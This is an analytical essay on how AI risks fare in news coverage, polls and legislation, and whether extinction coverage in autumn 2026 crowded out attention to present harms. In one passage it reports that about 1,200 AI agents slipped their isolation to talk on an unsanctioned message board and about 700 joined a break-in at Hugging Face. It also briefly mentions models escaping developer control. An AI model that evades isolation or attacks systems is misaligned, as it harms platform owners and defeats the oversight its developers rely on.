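Most of the public argument about AI concerns eight risks: sexual deepfakes, chatbots that harm children or encourage suicide, data centres that push up power bills, job losses, discrimination, copyright, cyberattacks and bioweapons, and loss of human control. News outlets, comedians, voters and legislators give these risks very different weight. Job loss, for example, gets one of the largest shares of coverage but has produced almost no law.

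### What the news covers

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) counted the AI harms that news outlets around the world report. They collected links to about 1.2 million English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that mentioned any of 41 AI-related terms. They kept only articles from national outlets whose political leaning an independent website had rated. Many of these were behind paywalls or no longer online, so they could download the text of only 42,853.

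GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then listed the harms that each article described. It found harms in 16,312 articles from 157 outlets in 27 countries. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these harms into categories by hand, with almost perfect agreement, and the model sorted the rest.

Of the 16,312 articles, 50.6% described harm to society, including economic harm such as job loss (25.3%) and the use of AI to deceive or manipulate people, especially in politics (18.5%). Another category, law and rights, appeared in 32.9% and included privacy (13.6%) and discrimination (13.0%). Effects on users' minds, such as emotional damage and over-reliance, appeared in 14.2%. Harmful content, which covers sexual deepfakes, child abuse material and instructions for biological weapons, appeared in 8.3%. Existential risk appeared in 7.2% and environmental damage in 1.9%. An article could count in several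 categories.

In those years, stories about present harms far outnumbered stories about extinction. The 7.2% comes to about 1,180 articles, under 3% of all the AI articles the researchers downloaded. These counts make it hard to argue that doomsday stories had pushed other harms out of the news by 2024, although they don't measure how prominent each story was. Right-leaning outlets reported existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental harm much less often (0.7% against 2.4%).

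The model sorted harms fairly roughly, scoring 0.60 against the human coders on a scale where 1 is perfect. It put about 15% of the harms the coders had checked into a plainly wrong category. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the six of 12 categories in which the model found at least 70% of the cases the coders had identified. The dropped categories include failures and security of AI systems, so the study gives no share for cyberattacks.

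The sample also ends just as two of the risks were becoming big stories. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, and most of the national debate about data centres came after that. A count for 2026 would almost certainly put the environmental share well above 1.9%.

### John Oliver's three segments

Oliver has devoted three main segments to AI, and each blamed somebody different. On 26 February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, he argued that the problem with current systems was that they were stupid in ways nobody could predict, and he spent little time on machines escaping human control. One of his examples was a hiring tool that had favoured applicants called Jared who had played lacrosse at school. He blamed companies for using software whose decisions they could not explain. He wanted them to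 open it to inspection, and pointed to the rules the European Union was then drafting.

On 22 June 2025 Oliver covered "AI slop", the cheap machine-made pictures and videos that were filling social media. The harm was spread thinly among people fooled by fake disaster photographs and artists whose work the pictures imitated. Platforms that pay for popular posts shared the blame with the thousands of people who make them. Oliver did not recommend a law. He paid Michael Jones, a chainsaw carver whose work AI images had copied, to make a real sculpture of a piece of slop.

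The segment of 26 April 2026 focused much more clearly on the companies that make chatbots. According to The A.V. Club's *John Oliver unloads on the companies peddling AI chatbots*, he said that they had "rushed to market" with little thought for the consequences. He described a man whose chatbot convinced him he had invented a new kind of mathematics, and a teenager who died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him. He criticised the head of Nomi, which makes AI companions, for defending bots that stay in character with a user in crisis. He also argued, roughly as a lawyer would in a negligence case, that companies that say they are now fixing their chatbots are admitting that the products were not ready for release.

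Burgers and Brugman found that satire tends to persuade more when it names its target, so the chatbot segment had a better chance of changing minds than the one on slop. But the chatbot segment also drew the most serious objection.

A writer for Techdirt who works on AI and suicide accused Oliver of reducing a complicated death to a single cause. Many of the people in the lawsuits had shown warning signs before they ever used a chatbot, and journalists who focus on the chatbot rarely ask why nobody acted on those signs. Guidance for journalists warns against single explanations and stigmatising language, and the writer found both in the segment. Oliver cited a study in which one in eight young people had used chatbots for mental health support, but left out that more than 90% of them said it had helped. Some people tell a chatbot things they would not tell a doctor, for fear that the doctor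 might call the police or have them committed.

The Techdirt writer also thinks that holding companies liable whenever a user comes to harm could backfire. Their safest response would be to end any conversation about suicide or paste in a hotline number, which some people in distress find dismissive. Social media companies reacted to similar pressure by making such conversations harder to have.

That is a good argument against careless liability rules, but it does not clear the companies. The 90% figure is self-reported, and people who died after using a chatbot could not answer the survey. The lawsuits are just as one-sided, since nobody sues over a conversation that helped. The writer also takes recent improvements in chatbots as a sign that the companies were not wilfully blind, but the companies may have made them because families sued. Nobody has yet shown whether chatbots raise or lower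 the number of suicides overall.

None of the three segments seems to have led to a law. California passed rules on companion chatbots six months before Oliver's chatbot segment, and President Trump signed the federal law on sexual deepfakes a month before Oliver's segment on AI slop.

### Many people worry about AI, but few put it first

A poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026 found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers and to keeping AI under human control, with little difference between Republicans and Democrats. In a Quinnipiac poll the same week, 91% said guardrails on AI were important, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

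Yet few Americans choose AI when pollsters limit how many issues they can name. For *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked voters in July which one issue they would most like candidates for Congress to talk about, without offering a list. The economy came first with 29%, and AI did not reach the 4% needed to appear in the published results. In a poll that Puck (2026) published the same month, voters could pick two issues from a list, and 4% picked AI while 45% picked the cost of living. When AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) asked Americans for up to five problems that the government should work on in the coming year, AI was not among the ten most common answers.

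More people name AI when a poll lets them call every issue important. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), an AP-NORC poll in October found that 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues in their vote. The economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), healthcare (69%) and the Iran war (64%) were all far ahead. The difference between under 4% and 35% for AI depends mainly on whether people had to leave out another issue to name it.

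Many people worry about AI but rank it low among political issues, largely because they can tell a pollster that guardrails are important without ranking AI above anything else. To put AI first, a person has to place it ahead of groceries, which she pays for every week, while the AI harms she fears are mostly ones she may face later. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), published on election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the top issue.

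The parties also give voters little reason to prefer one over the other on AI. In July, 51% of adults told Daniller and colleagues that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. On the survey's 11 other subjects, from abortion to the budget deficit, that share never exceeded 33%. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither could do a good job. A voter who wants strict rules on AI but trusts neither party to write them has no reason to base her vote on AI.

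Senior congressional staffers also rarely expect AI to be a top issue for voters. In Punchbowl News' spring survey of them, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% included inflation among the three issues that would matter most to voters, and 6% included AI or data centres.

Data centres are a partial exception. Gallup found in October that 30% of registered voters considered data-centre construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for the war with Iran. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% opposed building an AI data centre in their community. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of voters surveyed disliked elected officials who supported a data centre in their area, while 8% liked them. Even among Republicans, the figures were 44% and 14%. Opposition this strong can worry county commissioners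 even when few voters rank the issue first.

People may be reacting to data centers themselves more than to AI. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, said that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* attributes the protests to utility bills and noise, and little to beliefs about AI or party loyalty. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, found that opinion had worsened since January on both energy costs and the environment, though many people were still unsure.

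It is harder to say which AI harm people fear most, because pollsters rarely ask about all of them in the same way. A Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025 asked about some of them in the same way and found that 57% of American adults were highly concerned about AI weakening connections between people, 56% about job losses and 55% about biased decisions. Fear of extinction appears to rank lower, since the Seismic Foundation found that people put it last among their worries about AI. The eight in ten who want AI kept under human control do not necessarily fear extinction, since many of them probably had in mind something like a person checking a computer's decision about a loan.

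### From a Texas school to the Take It Down Act

Congress has not passed a general AI law. Its main statute against a specific AI harm is the Take It Down Act of 2025, whose history shows how a story can lead to a law.

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, used an AI app to make nude images from ordinary photographs of her and her friends, and shared them on Snapchat. Her family spent about nine months trying to get the pictures removed. Snapchat took them down only after the office of Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, contacted the company. Also in October 2023, girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, found out that boys had made similar images of them. One of the girls, Francesca Mani, also 14, began giving interviews and lobbying with her mother. In January 2024 fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X and drew tens of millions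 of views.

Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced their bill in June 2024. The bill made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Senate passed it that December, but it died when Congress stripped down its year-end spending package. The senators reintroduced it in January 2025, and the Senate passed it again in February. Melania Trump campaigned for it in March and invited Berry to the president's address to Congress. The House approved it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, 19 months after the incident in Aledo.

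News coverage gave legislators identifiable witnesses, and the delay at Snapchat gave them a specific failure to fix. The bill also needed much less new law than most AI risks would, because nearly every state already banned sharing real intimate pictures without consent, and the drafters could extend that offence to fake ones. Meta, Snap and TikTok supported the bill. The opposition came mainly from civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which warned that people could use the 48-hour rule to have lawful material taken down. Their objection was reasonable, but few members of Congress wanted to vote against a bill meant to help teenage victims.

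Nineteen months seems fast only because the count starts late. Journalists reported on face-swapped pornography in late 2017, and Virginia banned sharing it in 2019. The early victims included many famous women, and Congress did nothing for them. Free apps later let schoolboys make fake pornography of their classmates.

The duty on platforms began only on 19 May 2026. Around the New Year, users of X had got its chatbot Grok to undress women, and some children, in photographs posted on the site. Britain had already gone further than the United States by making it an offence, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, to create a sexual image of an adult without consent, even if nobody else sees it. The government hurried to bring that offence into force after the Grok scandal.

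### What legislators did about the other risks

States moved quickly to regulate companion chatbots. New York's May 2025 budget requires companies offering AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to crisis services. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that October, adds protections for minors, including a reminder every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and lets injured users sue. The same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the company could show that they were not likely to encourage self-harm. Washington and Oregon passed their own laws in 2026.

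County boards and utility regulators handle most **data centre** issues. Texas passed a law in 2025 that makes very large electricity users pay more of the cost of connecting to the grid and lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. Oregon created a separate customer class so that households would not pay for data centres' growth. Maine's legislature voted in April 2026 for a statewide pause on large data centres, but the governor vetoed it.

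**Job losses** have led to very little regulation. New York added a box to the form employers use to announce mass layoffs, asking whether automation was a reason. California passed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying entirely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, but Newsom vetoed it.

Legislators acted early on **discrimination** by AI. In May 2024, Colorado passed a broad law requiring companies to take care that AI used in decisions about jobs, loans or housing did not discriminate. After pressure from industry, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law. Illinois took a simpler approach, amending its civil rights law to prohibit employers from using AI that discriminates, starting in January 2026.

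Courts have made the decisions on copyright. In June 2025 a federal judge found that Anthropic had acted lawfully in training its models on books it had bought, but not in keeping a library of pirated ones. The company then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. In Britain the House of Lords tried repeatedly in 2025 to make AI companies disclose whose work they had used, but the government defeated the attempt and promised reports on the subject.

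California and New York have each passed a single law covering **cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control**. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from causes such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack by an AI acting on its own, or a model that escapes its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties. Federal action on these dangers has relied largely on voluntary promises, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026.

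The European Union instead passed one law for many risks. Its AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses, regulates others according to how dangerous they are, and requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks including loss of control. Even under this one law, the treatment of different harms has diverged. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules on uses such as hiring until December 2027 and, in the same deal, to ban AI tools that make sexual images of people without consent.

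Federal politicians have shown a similar preference. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for years, after critics said it would leave children unprotected. That December, President Trump ordered officials to draft a federal law overriding state AI rules, but told them to exempt state laws on child safety and most of those on data centres.

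### Do four features explain which risks reach law?

A plausible hypothesis is that a risk reaches law sooner when it has four features:

- **Identifiable victims.** Particular people can say that AI harmed them and testify about it.
- **An existing remedy.** Some branch of law already covers something similar, so legislators can extend it.
- **A pending decision.** A court, board or regulator has to rule on the matter whether or not a legislature acts. A bill does not count, because every law was once a bill and the feature would then explain nothing.
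- **Weak organised opposition.** No well-funded group is working to stop new rules.

The table compares the eight risks. The news figures come from Allaham and colleagues, and the last column is a judgement about which features were clearly present.

| Risk | Share of stories on AI harm, 2022–24 | Public view in the US | Law so far in the US | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Part of harmful content (8.3%) | No comparable figure | Federal statute and many state laws | Victims, remedy, weak opposition |
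| Chatbots and children or suicide | Mostly part of effects on users' minds (14.2%) | 57% highly concerned about weaker human connection | Several state laws | Victims, remedy, decision |
| Data centres and power bills | Part of environmental harm (1.9%) | 72% oppose one in their community | Local refusals, some state rules on costs | Victims, remedy, decision |
| Jobs | Most of economic harm (25.3%) | 56% highly concerned | Almost none | None |
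| Discrimination | 13.0% | 55% highly concerned | Illinois, and a reduced law in Colorado | Remedy |
| Copyright | Part of law and rights (32.9%) | No comparable figure | Court rulings and settlements | Victims, remedy, decision |
| Cyberattacks and bioweapons | No separate figure | No comparable figure | Transparency laws in California and New York | None |
| Loss of control | Existential risk (7.2%) | About 80% want human control to be a priority | The same laws in California and New York | None |

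News coverage poorly predicts which AI risks are legislated. Economic harm received about three times as many stories as the whole category that includes sexual deepfakes, but the federal statute addresses deepfakes. Public concern is no better a predictor. People are about as concerned about jobs as about biased decisions, but Illinois and Colorado have acted on bias.

The four features match the pattern of legislation somewhat better. Deepfakes are the only risk whose regulation faces weak opposition, and the only one with its own federal statute. Job loss has none of the four features, and almost no law addresses it. Workers who lose their jobs seldom know whether AI was the reason, American employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, and most businesses would resist a rule that stopped them automating.

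Loss of control is the clearest exception. Nobody has died from it, no older branch of law fits it, and large parts of the industry have fought rules about it, yet two big states have legislated. The cause seems to be a committed movement with money and a drafted bill, which can apparently play part of the role that victims play for other causes. Safety groups backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have exposed companies to lawsuits, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then asked a panel of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, a much milder bill that requires disclosure instead and that Anthropic endorsed.

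Discrimination is a different kind of exception. Colorado passed its first law on it a year before the Take It Down Act, although the law had strong opponents and few victims could prove what had happened to them. But it never took effect in its original form. An early law may not last if the companies it regulates organise against it afterwards, much as the net neutrality rules lasted only until the other party controlled the Federal Communications Commission.

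Copyright, like chatbots and data centres, has three of the four features, but it has no federal AI statute. Judges were already hearing the authors' lawsuits, so legislators could wait. County boards have the same role for data centres. A pending decision may therefore be a better guide to who settles a question than to how soon a law appears.

Opposition also depends more on the bill than on the risk. Newsom signed one chatbot bill and vetoed another on the same day, though both responded to the same deaths. Companies fight hardest against rules that would keep a product off the market or expose them to large damages, and much less against rules that require them to publish a plan. Legislators who want to be seen acting on a risk can nearly always find a version that draws little enough opposition to pass. That would explain why so many of these laws require notices and reports.

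Eight risks are also too few to test four features properly, and anyone who fills in the last column already knows which laws passed, so a bill that passed easily looks weakly opposed. A fairer test would use individual bills. Legislatures in 38 states adopted about 100 measures on AI in 2025 and rejected or ignored many more. Without knowing the outcome, researchers could score each bill from its text, the list of witnesses and the lobbying records available before the vote, and then check whether the features predicted which bills passed. They could also record how much each bill would have cost the companies it covered, which may matter more than any of the four features.

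## The extinction coverage of autumn 2026 and whether it crowded out other harms

Up to 2024, about 7% of the news articles that described an AI harm mentioned extinction. For two or three weeks in September 2026, extinction from AI was one of the biggest stories in the United States. That autumn is a useful test of the complaint that extinction stories draw attention away from present harms, although a hacking scandal, new federal controls on AI models and an election campaign also drew attention.

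### From a resignation post to a White House summit

Jacob Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI developers sincerely thought their work might kill everyone before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, then posted his estimate that the chance was above 10%. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), CBS, the BBC, the *Guardian* and Axios reported the warnings.

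Television coverage soon followed. Coxon told Bret Baier of Fox News that he saw "hard proof that we don't know how to control" very intelligent systems, and told Ari Melber of MS NOW that it could be "lights out" for humanity. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026), a column of 14 September, described a "tidal wave" of coverage and doubted that reporters who cover everything from politics to war could judge a risk on which experts disagree. By then politicians in both parties were calling for hearings or a pause in research. When asked whether he had concerns about AI, President Trump replied, "I don't have any."

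Some of the publicity was planned. Lambert (2026) points out in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted. On the same day, the podcaster Joe Rogan released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also warns of extinction. Lambert, an AI researcher, suspects that Coxon asked safety groups to spread the post, but offers no evidence. He calls the result "opportunistic media coordination" and thinks nobody involved expected it to spread so far.

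Planning explains the first day of coverage better than the weeks that followed. Safety groups had been publicising warnings for years, and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over similar worries in 2024 without a comparable reaction. Lambert thinks the public had become more willing to listen. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had also announced a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics. Lambert has no stake in the extinction argument, since he thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks seriously.

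On 24 September Karl Bode, who considered the whole story hype, wrote that "nothing changed" as a result of it. Five days later Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House, where they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

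Welch (2026), in *'The Daily Show' Takes Down Trump's 'Morally Binding' Agreement With AI CEOs*, describes Jordan Klepper's response to the accord on *The Daily Show* the next night. Klepper took the phrase "morally binding" as proof that everyone was doomed and compared the meeting to the Last Supper, "if everyone there believed they were the Son of God".

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to the newsletter Transformer in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026). On 16 November *The Daily Show* ran a segment by Jon Stewart about AI. The newsletter BetoMedia reposted it in *Maybe we don’t need A.I. after all* (2026), with a caption saying that people had managed without AI before and that regulation was needed "NOW".

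Reuters reported the next official step on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Neither *Daily Show* segment can have caused the accord, since Klepper's aired a day after it and Stewart's seven weeks after. The December deadlines put into practice promises the companies had made before either segment aired. Viewers who agreed with Klepper or Stewart also had no docket to comment on, because a voluntary agreement needs no comment period. Klepper's segment, if it had any effect, probably kept the announcement from raising trust in the companies, as satire seemed to do in the McDonald's experiments.

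### What the polls registered

Nobody appears to have published a count of the autumn's news stories by type of harm, or an analysis of Google searches that separates people worried about AI from people looking for a chatbot. The remaining evidence is polls, but most of those taken after Coxon's post asked questions that pollsters had not asked in the same words before it.

In October 2025, a Yahoo News/YouGov survey asked 1,770 adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and found that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely. The gap is more likely due to differences in question wording and in who was surveyed than to belief in extinction halving in eight months.

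The September figures look much higher than Jain's but not much higher than Yahoo's. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. A person can be concerned about a threat, or see a moderate risk of it, while thinking it unlikely, so neither figure shows a rise from 53% or 27%.

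Headlines overstated the poll results. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on a Politico poll in which most Americans thought that AI could destroy humanity, but many people think that without being terrified. In the Yahoo survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

YouGov repeated one question from 2023, when it asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. That year, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that since 2023 concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals and gone from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

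Coxon's resignation can account for only part of the 19-point increase among liberals, and possibly very little of it. The two polls were three years apart, and some of the rise came well before he resigned. YouGov had already found more concern about the end of the human race later in 2025 than in March of that year.

Views on the risks of AI in general also differed by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll taken on 18–21 September, found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In the same month, Democrats and Republicans had nearly identical views on whether the government should keep AI under human control. The parties seem to agree more on that aim than on how urgent the danger is.

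Coxon appears to have tried to reach conservatives. On Fox he praised Trump as a dealmaker and agreed with him that climate "doomsday scenarios were overplayed". Bode quotes these remarks as evidence that Coxon is an unreliable narrator. The remarks may have made Coxon more credible to some Republican viewers, but no poll measured that.

Polls that make people choose between issues barely moved. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, 1% of Americans named the advancement of computers and technology in both August and September 2026. Gallup started its September interviews on the first of the month, a week before the post, so some respondents answered too early to have heard of Coxon. YouGov conducted its poll after the post, on 2–5 October. *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (YouGov, 2026) reports that inflation, the top issue for four years, had become more important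 than ever.

Jain's June survey helps explain why a wave of extinction stories might not push AI up such lists. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Although 27% thought extinction likely, nearly all of them (25% of the whole sample) left AI out of their top two. So only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and prioritized AI, and most of the 6% who prioritized it were apparently concerned about something other than extinction.

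The heaviest coverage seems to have lasted about two weeks. By 24 September, Bode was describing Coxon's Fox appearance as part of the "tail end" of the news cycle. He had reasons to want it over, and the subject came back with the accord a few days later, but the short burst of coverage still resembles Anthony Downs's second stage, alarmed discovery. It is unknown whether concern about extinction stayed higher, and finding out would require asking the same YouGov question again in November or December.

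### Other explanations for the accord

The case for crediting the coverage with Trump's shift on AI rests on timing. He had no concerns about AI in mid-September, and about two weeks later he hosted a summit on it. But his administration had been intervening in AI for months. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes these steps as a de facto licensing system.

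The July break-in at Hugging Face is a stronger rival. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot". The break-in gave officials a victim and a documented failure, which extinction warnings could not.

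The break-in may also have caused the coverage. Lambert thinks it helped make the public receptive to Coxon's warning, and Bode writes that a recent run of hacks by AI agents drove Coxon to speak out. If either is right, the break-in could have produced the headlines and the accord separately, making the headlines look more influential than they were. At least one official response clearly came from the break-in. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

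The companies signed the voluntary accord five weeks before the election. It let the president respond to calls for action from both parties without asking Congress for a law, and its provision for outside auditors was close to the independent safety standards that most people in the Quinnipiac poll supported. But few voters ranked AI high enough to punish him for doing nothing, so the campaign explains the date of the summit better than it explains the decision to act.

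Companies generally prefer promises they write themselves to duties a court can enforce, which helps explain the form the response took. Bode expected something worse, "protectionist" laws that would entrench the largest firms. The December commitments do not fit that prediction yet, because they cover six very large companies and put no burden on smaller rivals. Standards that the government later applies to every company could still fit it.

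Bode also wrote that nobody was slowing down, which was true in September. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Bode was therefore wrong that no company would slow down, but much closer to right about the likely effect.

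Something similar happened in 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the Biden White House. The government had also started earlier that time, as Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of four AI companies at the beginning of May. In both years voluntary promises came shortly after a burst of extinction warnings, and no general federal law followed within the next few months.

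Most plausibly, the September coverage brought the accord forward and made it a public event, while the break-in and the June measures were the main reasons for it. Dated drafts would settle much of this. If officials had a text or a guest list before 8 September, Coxon can have influenced little more than how the accord was presented.

### Experiments with extinction headlines

The best direct evidence on crowding out comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, a 2025 PNAS paper by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose their hypotheses after seeing the data.

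Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or described its benefits. Participants then said how concerned they were about a range of risks. Across the experiments, they worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce concern about immediate harms.

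This is strong evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry about AI and that worrying about extinction uses it up. The experiments are also large, and random assignment means the headlines, not the readers' earlier opinions, produced the difference.

However, people who rate each risk separately can be very concerned about all of them. Polls that let people call every issue important have the same weakness. Hoes and Gilardi's result would be harder to dispute if participants had also divided a fixed public budget of, say, 100 million dollars among preventing deepfakes, retraining workers and stopping AI from escaping control. Extinction headlines might change how participants divide the money without changing their ratings.

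Reading a few headlines in a survey is also far less exposure than viewers got in September 2026, when several networks covered the subject for days. Longer exposure might increase concern about extinction further, but it might also bore people or lead them to hear about other AI harms in the same reports.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but adds that they don't settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. That claim is about the people who write the plans, so a survey of newspaper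 readers cannot test it.

### A talk at Harvard

A survey from March 2026 tested a much longer message on a far smaller audience. On 11 March, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction, and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

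Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared attendees' answers to anonymous surveys taken before and after the event. The surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went on largely unimpeded. They matched both answers for 89 of roughly 180 people. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median jumped 20 points because people chose from seven ranges and the middle person moved up by one range. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for six and stayed the same for 54.

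The newcomers moved most:

| How much people had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These groups started with similar estimates, so the differences between them appeared only after the event. That resembles the finding that media attention has the most effect on unfamiliar subjects, and it gives some support to campaigners who say the public has never heard the argument. But the top row represents only nine people who raised their estimates, and the bottom row only two who lowered them.

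The audience was also unusual. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book about everyone dying, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. In a national poll of 1,001 voters in July 2023, 70% agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answered nearly the same question about probability, and their median answer was 5%.

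The study had no comparison group, and the speaker and the moderator ran it themselves. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a talk may feel pressure to agree with it. They did not ask about deepfakes, jobs or any other present harm, so the survey can't show whether attention to extinction crowded out attention to those harms. At most it suggests that a long, serious discussion can raise belief in extinction risk among people willing to attend one.

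### Did attention to present harms fall?

In a YouGov survey taken before the coverage, 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 84% who were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about personal privacy and 79% about children's development. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. In the same poll, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

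Nothing in the September polls suggests that worries about other harms weakened, as they should have if extinction stories had crowded them out. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said its late-September results showed that Americans were significantly concerned about AI threatening humans but much more worried about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published ten days after Coxon's post, reported that Americans were hopeful about scientific advances, concerned that AI might take jobs, and in favour of slowing development without stopping it.

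Two other surveys probably reflect opinion before the extinction coverage more than during it. Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Gallup published that on 15 September, and its interviews usually take a couple of weeks, so most or all of them must have taken place before the extinction story drew wide coverage.

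Chapman University's annual survey of fears, published on 20 October, found that people were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change, cyberterrorism or not having enough money for the future (Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026)). Chapman has usually interviewed people months before publishing. Both surveys show that fear of AI's ordinary effects was already high when Coxon resigned.

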